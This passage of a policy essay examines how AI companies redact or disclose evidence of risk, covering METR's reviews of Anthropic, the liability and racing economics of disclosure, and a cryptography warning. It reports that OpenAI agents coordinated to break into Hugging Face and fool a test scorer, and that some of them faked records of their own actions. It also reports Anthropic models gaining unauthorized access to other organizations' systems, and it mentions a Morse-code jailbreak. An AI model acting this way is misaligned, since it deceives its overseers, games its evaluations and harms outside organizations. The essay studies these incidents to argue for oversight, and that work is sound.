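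Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. So readers learned that the examples mattered, but not what they were. There could be a reason to withhold the examples even if they had no commercial value, because an account of how monitoring fails could help a person or a model evade it.

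Two weeks later, Anthropic made much heavier use of its right to redact. From August to October, METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than expected. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by explaining that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

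Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." It may not want its competitors to catch up, or it may think that a faster race would be more dangerous for everyone, or both. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on December 4 that the information was also "highly commercially sensitive" and that the company could not show the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify.

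The missing evidence matters because the rate is uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. One of METR's estimates moved between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment about which figure to believe, because most of the evidence that might settle the question is missing.

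METR could at least point out a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, though less than twofold. In the private version, Brinsa writes, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

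SB 53 did little to limit these redactions. The law requires redactions to be necessary, but only in documents a developer publishes to comply with it. METR was publishing its own assessment, under an agreement that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether the findings depended on it. Otherwise, readers might not have known that they were seeing only part of the evidence.

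### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face cut the agents off two days later.

By July 22, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents were responsible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the company's first account was that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. In early August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI added that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

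Meanwhile, OpenAI had let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, gave a considerably different account of the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the codes, but thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

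It matters to people who have to prevent the next incident whether agents are only trying to get the answers to a test or are working together to deceive whatever is grading them. A company can address the first problem by guarding the answers, but the second is more general. About 7 percent of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read had also faked part of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests.

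OpenAI was more forthcoming than it had to be. It had planned for the investigators to stay two days, but invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators' private report included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI gave the same reason for removing some figures and part of one agent's name. METR wrote that, apart from what it noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

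The limits on what the investigators could study probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. They agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how far the security breach went. METR's report doesn't give a reason for these limits. Trade secrecy is one possibility, but others are that OpenAI's own investigation was still going on and that there was too much data for three people to read in six days. METR also admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions about the text. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have to worry about being invited back.

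It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the only category of reportable incident that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents did fake records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and lawyers could argue about whether a scorer counts as monitoring. If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

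A company may also fail to disclose an incident because it doesn't know about it. On July 30 Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether there were other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, described a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company found it after collecting transcripts to share with METR, then searched about 481 million more and found no others as serious.

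## Do the justifications hold when the risk is catastrophic?

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 did limited damage. AI companies and legislators also worry about disasters that could kill a great many people, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help. When the risk is that large, a company's commercial reasons for hiding evidence of danger become weaker. But the case for keeping information from people who might cause such a disaster becomes stronger, and a warning to everyone at risk would reach them too.

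### When the company could never pay

Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that AI developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable models, while third parties who have no choice bear most of the risk. If someone used a model to make a virus that caused an epidemic, almost everyone would be a third party, including the company's own customers, because they would be no safer from the virus if they stopped using the model.

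The threat of a lawsuit also loses much of its effect. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since he can't lose more than he has. He may take too little care, or do something he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. Similarly, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

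Suppose an AI company expects to earn $30 billion from a new model, and this is also the model's whole value to society. There is a 1 percent chance that someone will use the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion, so society's expected loss is $100 billion. But the company has only $200 billion to lose, including its future profits, so its own expected loss is $2 billion.

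The company will therefore release the model, although this leaves society $70 billion worse off on average. It will also refuse to spend $3 billion on a safeguard that would halve the risk. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but the company's own expected loss by only $1 billion.

Nobody knows the probability of such a disaster, and experts disagree widely. In this example, releasing the model is good for society only if the chance of an epidemic is below 0.3 percent, but profitable for the company at any chance below 15 percent. If one expert put the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent, the public would need to know which was right, while the company could believe either and still go ahead. Evidence about the risk is therefore worth far more to the public than to the company that holds it.

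Insurance would cover little of this gap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, or 0.2 percent of the loss in the example. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt most AI startups, but not Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since then, but no company could pay $10 trillion.

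Companies have other reasons to be careful, including that their executives would be among the potential victims. Trout also describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that could be ruined by an accident may take more care than is efficient, because it would also lose its future profits. But in the same model, the firm takes too little care if it is more afraid of going bankrupt through poor performance, which is a reasonable fear for a startup that is losing money and has strong competitors.

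Weil would make companies pay earlier. If a model caused a small disaster that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such a noisy signal would make companies more careful. Weil concedes that the proposal wouldn't work for catastrophes that come without warning. Courts would also have to find out about the small disasters, and a company that was free to keep them secret could prevent that.

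### What happens to the four arguments

In the chemical example, a regulator could preserve the firm's incentive to innovate by keeping its method secret, and still make it pay its neighbors for any harm. This compromise fails if the harm would be more than the firm could ever pay. The regulator must then be able to require the safeguard, or stop the release, before anyone gets hurt.

The property argument still gives owners no right to endanger people. The scale of the risk matters more when it is unclear whether a document reveals a danger or only a method. The state can compensate an owner whose commercial secret it wrongly publishes, as the Supreme Court expected it to do for Monsanto, but nobody can compensate people who die because a company wrongly hid a danger. This is a good reason to disclose when in doubt. It doesn't apply to information that could help an attacker, since publishing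 that by mistake could also kill people.

Using the unjust enrichment argument against the company has a similar problem. After a catastrophe, there might be no court to make the company return its gains and few people left to receive them. But as the Kentucky cave case showed, a claim to someone's gains doesn't always require a loss, so in principle it could apply before a catastrophe. The AI company in the example saved $3 billion by leaving out the safeguard, at the expense of everyone it exposed to the extra risk. A regulator could take that saving away, but only if it knew about the risk.

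Freedom of enterprise is easiest to defend when people can avoid the business. Mill would let a man cross an unsafe bridge once he knew about the danger, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic. The worry about political pressure does become more serious, however, because a lawyer can connect almost any feature of a powerful model with some possible disaster. A vague duty to report "catastrophic risks" would therefore let officials demand nearly any information, which is a reason to list the required facts in advance, as with other hazards.

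### When a test result gives away the method

AI companies have better arguments for secrecy than these. One is that a test result can help a rival match the model's abilities. If a company reports that its model failed a virology test, then passed it after two weeks of training on simulated laboratory work, competitors know what to try. Even if it reports only that the model passed, they learn that passing is possible.

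The company can usually leave out the training, the dates and the earlier failure. Officials preparing for an attack need to know what the model can do, not how it was trained. Rivals also have some interest in sharing tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share.

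It is harder to say how much rivals gain from learning that something is possible. The news could save them years if they had given up on it, but they gain almost nothing if they already expect it. A company that wants to keep even the bare result from the public should have to explain to an outsider why its rivals are more likely to have given up than to expect it.

### Would publication speed up the race?

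Another argument for secrecy is that disclosure would make competitors reckless. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can give up some performance for safety. The best performer wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The three were surprised to find that the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other.

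For example, suppose complete safety lowers performance by one unit, and the leader is 0.1 units ahead of a rival that would skip safety to win. The leader can stay ahead only by limiting its safety level to about 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. It might have been more careful if it hadn't known how close its rival was.

But a leader that learns it is 0.8 units ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) compared these two effects in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and found that making capabilities public was more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead made victory nearly certain. When luck and other factors also mattered, publicity often made the race safer. They think real technology races are more like the second case, but nobody has measured how decisive a small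 lead in AI is. A small lead could become more decisive if companies increasingly use their best models to build better ones.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of the worry. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice had a higher immediate payoff and moved them ahead faster, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose it. Telling a company that it is behind could therefore be dangerous, though companies find this out anyway when a rival releases a better model.

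Secrecy can also make a race worse, because companies can't tell whether their rivals have slowed down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI so that safety research could catch up, and other industry leaders supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm can secretly speed up, and its rival finds out only after a delay.

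If safety research advances at 40 percent of a firm's top speed, a firm that cheats for six months before its rival notices gains a lead worth 3.6 months of work at full speed. If the rival notices after one month, the lead is only 0.6 months. Faster detection makes cheating less attractive, so Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track and report their internal progress.

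How much transparency helps depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant annual risk of disaster below 12 percent, mutual restraint can't last under the paper's assumptions, even with a very short delay. If the risk is above 30 percent, restraint can last no matter how long the delay is. Between those levels, transparency can determine whether restraint lasts. Firms could sustain restraint with a delay of up to about three months at a risk of 13 percent, and up to about nine months at 15 percent.

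These figures are only illustrations, and the model assumes two firms that seek only profit. Transparency also doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms could still race. But the model is a counterexample to the claim that secrecy is always the safer choice in a race. A company that uses the race to justify its silence may even be prolonging the problem, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

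The racing argument is most convincing for training methods. Weil worries that if a leading company reveals how it trained a model, others will catch up, and the leaders may then move faster and take less care. That is a good reason not to publish the method, but a weaker reason to hide what the model can do. It doesn't justify withholding either from a regulator, because a regulator isn't competing with the companies.

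### Would companies stop testing?

AI companies, like chemical companies, may decide not to look for bad results that they would have to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. It notes that companies gain customers by publishing evidence of what their models can do, but that reporting risks may expose them to lawsuits.

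For well-understood dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the answer is again to require the test, but a legislator can't require a test that nobody has invented. The Singapore Consensus describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after the system's release. Finding such weaknesses takes curiosity, and a company may stop paying people to look for them if it expects their findings to bring immediate bad publicity.

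A regulator could therefore treat voluntary tests more leniently. The company would report the results in confidence and get some time to fix any problem before the results became public, but it would still have to delay the release if the danger was serious. Nobody knows how many useful tests companies would abandon without this protection. A regulator could find out by comparing how much companies test under different rules, if companies had to report which tests they run.

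### Who is in danger from the information?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." The dangerous information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, because someone who knows that a weapon is possible may work out the details. Even repeating public information can increase the danger if it draws an attacker's attention to the most promising method.

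Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include trade secrets. He lists an "intellectual property hazard," the risk that another firm will obtain a company's secrets and weaken its competitive position. He also observes that a criminal faces an information hazard when someone might tell the police where he is. So a company that calls a document an information hazard still has to say who would be harmed, and whether the public should want to prevent that harm.

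Security and trade secrecy call for different treatment as reasons to withhold information. A company that withholds a virus sequence for security should do so even if the sequence is commercially worthless, and should be willing to show it to an official with the right expertise and a secure computer. A company protecting a trade secret will stop caring once its competitors have the information, even though an attacker might still want it. If a company refuses to show something even to a trusted official, it is probably worried about more than attackers.

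### The cryptography warning

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies urged everyone to move to those standards quickly, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

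The statement did not name the affected algorithms, and the companies said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Security is a good reason to withhold the methods, because an attacker could use them against systems that will take years to replace, and a bank can protect itself by adopting the new standards without knowing how the attack works.

Anthropic had been more open when the danger was smaller. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. This difference suggests that Anthropic withheld the methods in December mainly for security reasons, not competitive ones.

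The case for withholding the dates is weaker. They might help a foreign government estimate how fast the models are improving, but without them the public can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly. Someone independent should be able to check that claim.

The public also had trouble working out how worried to be. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology urged all organizations to hurry, but it did not name a vulnerable algorithm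 either (NIST, 2026).

Experts tried to guess what was being withheld. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one cryptography engineer studied which algorithms the NSA guidance flagged and inferred that the secret was probably an attack on a widely used type of encryption. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both of the main systems used on the web. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged meanwhile and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. Soghoian feared that panic would lead organizations to replace their encryption too hastily and cause outages.

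Bostrom had warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Naming the affected algorithms would have reduced the confusion but also shown attackers where to look. The better choice depends on how hard the attacks are to rediscover, which outsiders don't know. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could find some too. If so, secrecy would not delay attackers for long.

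Even a good security reason for withholding information doesn't entitle a company to decide alone. Anthropic and OpenAI know how their attacks work, but they can't know how quickly every hospital and bank could replace its equipment. They also have money at stake. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Consulting the government, as they did in December, was better than leaving the decision to their executives.

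Security reasons also do not normally justify hiding that a danger exists. The two companies revealed that weaknesses existed and told people how to protect themselves, without explaining the attacks. In rare cases, just knowing that an attack is possible would help someone carry it out. A company may then have to say nothing in public for a while, but it still has to tell someone who can act.

### Four ways to disclose

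| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone can check the evidence, prepare or object | Rivals and attackers can read it too |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Someone with legal power knows, and rivals don't | The public can't tell whether the regulator did anything |
| Independent audit with published conclusions | The public gets a judgment that the company didn't write | Readers have to trust an auditor who usually can't stop a release |
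| Delayed release | Defenders get time to act before attackers find out | It is useless if the disaster happens first |

A company can disclose different information to different people at different times. Suppose its model discovers a flaw in the software that runs hospital ventilators. The company should tell the manufacturer and the regulator that day. An auditor can confirm that the flaw is real, hospitals can get instructions, and the company can publish the details once most of the ventilators have been repaired. It should agree on a publication date at the start and let someone else decide on any extension, because it could otherwise keep finding reasons to delay.

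*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a range of options for evaluators who work inside a company, from publishing nothing to reporting in detail. Companies may be more willing to take part if nothing is published, but then outsiders can't judge the review, and the company is under no public pressure to fix the problems it found. The paper suggests that a company could have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the report. This would improve on METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information.

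An auditor also needs enough access to reach a useful conclusion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of access. An auditor who sees a company's own test results can interpret outside tests better and check the company's safety claims, but each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. That is a reason to give a few auditors full access rather than show many auditors only summaries.

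Some companies want to choose what they tell officials. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks for sharing test results. The developer said it would aim to share relevant information with governments if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but it would decide what to include. A regulator who receives only what the company considers relevant can't find risks the company has misjudged.

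### When the regulator can't be trusted

When a company discloses a danger confidentially, the public has to rely on someone it can't watch. In Tarasoff, telling the campus police was not enough to defeat the claim, and a company that reports a danger to an agency with no staff or legal power has not done enough either.

Suppose a regulator has a 40 percent chance of acting on a confidential report. In the AI model example, acting means requiring the safeguard, which would reduce expected harm by $50 billion, so the report is worth $20 billion on average. If a second body is equally likely to act and decides independently, the chance that at least one acts rises to 64 percent, and the second report adds $12 billion. Even if the second report also creates a 3 percent chance of a leak that would cost the company $100 billion, the expected loss is only $3 billion.

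The second report is much less useful if both bodies answer to the same politicians. A government may want its country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors, or it may be their customer. In the announcement about cryptography, the NSA and the other agencies stressed their commitment to American leadership in AI as well as to security. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that when governments use AI for sensitive work, neither they nor the developers have much incentive to disclose its failures. Trout notes that officials, like companies, can't compensate the victims of an existential disaster.

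The NSA has a more specific conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. But he argues that the American government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them and would risk losing access if they did.

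Confidential disclosure to an agency therefore meets a company's duty to third parties only if the agency can understand the evidence and has the power to act on it. The public should also know that a report exists, roughly what kind of danger it concerns, and what the agency decided. If the agency decides to do nothing, someone outside it, such as a legislative committee or an auditor with the right security clearance, should be able to review that decision. The company still has to reduce the danger itself if the agency won't act, and may have to delay or withdraw the model.

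Withdrawing a model won't be enough if the danger doesn't depend on the company. The cryptographic weaknesses, for example, would exist even if Anthropic and OpenAI closed. If a regulator tried to keep such a danger secret for years, the case for a limited public warning would become very strong, though the company would still have good reason to withhold the details of the attack.

### A capability, a score and a method

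Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The company knows that the model has this capability, that it scored 62 percent on a particular test, and that a certain training method improved its performance.

The company should normally announce that the capability exists before it releases the model. Health officials and legislators can use that information, and rivals learn little from it if they expected something similar. The company can limit access at the same time. OpenAI did roughly this in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, Axios reported. If the announcement would help an attacker, a short delay is reasonable, provided that the company tells a regulator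 immediately and someone outside the company can end the delay.

A regulator and an auditor should get the exact score, the test questions and the model's answers. The public usually needs only a range, such as whether the model helps a novice slightly, about as much as a textbook, or about as much as an expert would. Rivals learn less from a range about how close the race is, which matters if Armstrong and colleagues are right about it. But the regulator should set the ranges, because a company that chooses its own could put an alarming score into a reassuring category. The exact score can be published later, when competitors can no longer learn much from it about the company's position.

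The training method can usually stay secret from the public and from rivals. People preparing for an epidemic don't need it, and publishing it could help others build equally dangerous models. Auditors should still see as much of it as they need to check whether it has made the model dangerous in other ways, or whether the safeguards can be trained away. If the method by itself produces dangerous behavior, other developers need to know what to avoid, and the company can tell them without explaining how to make the rest of the model work.
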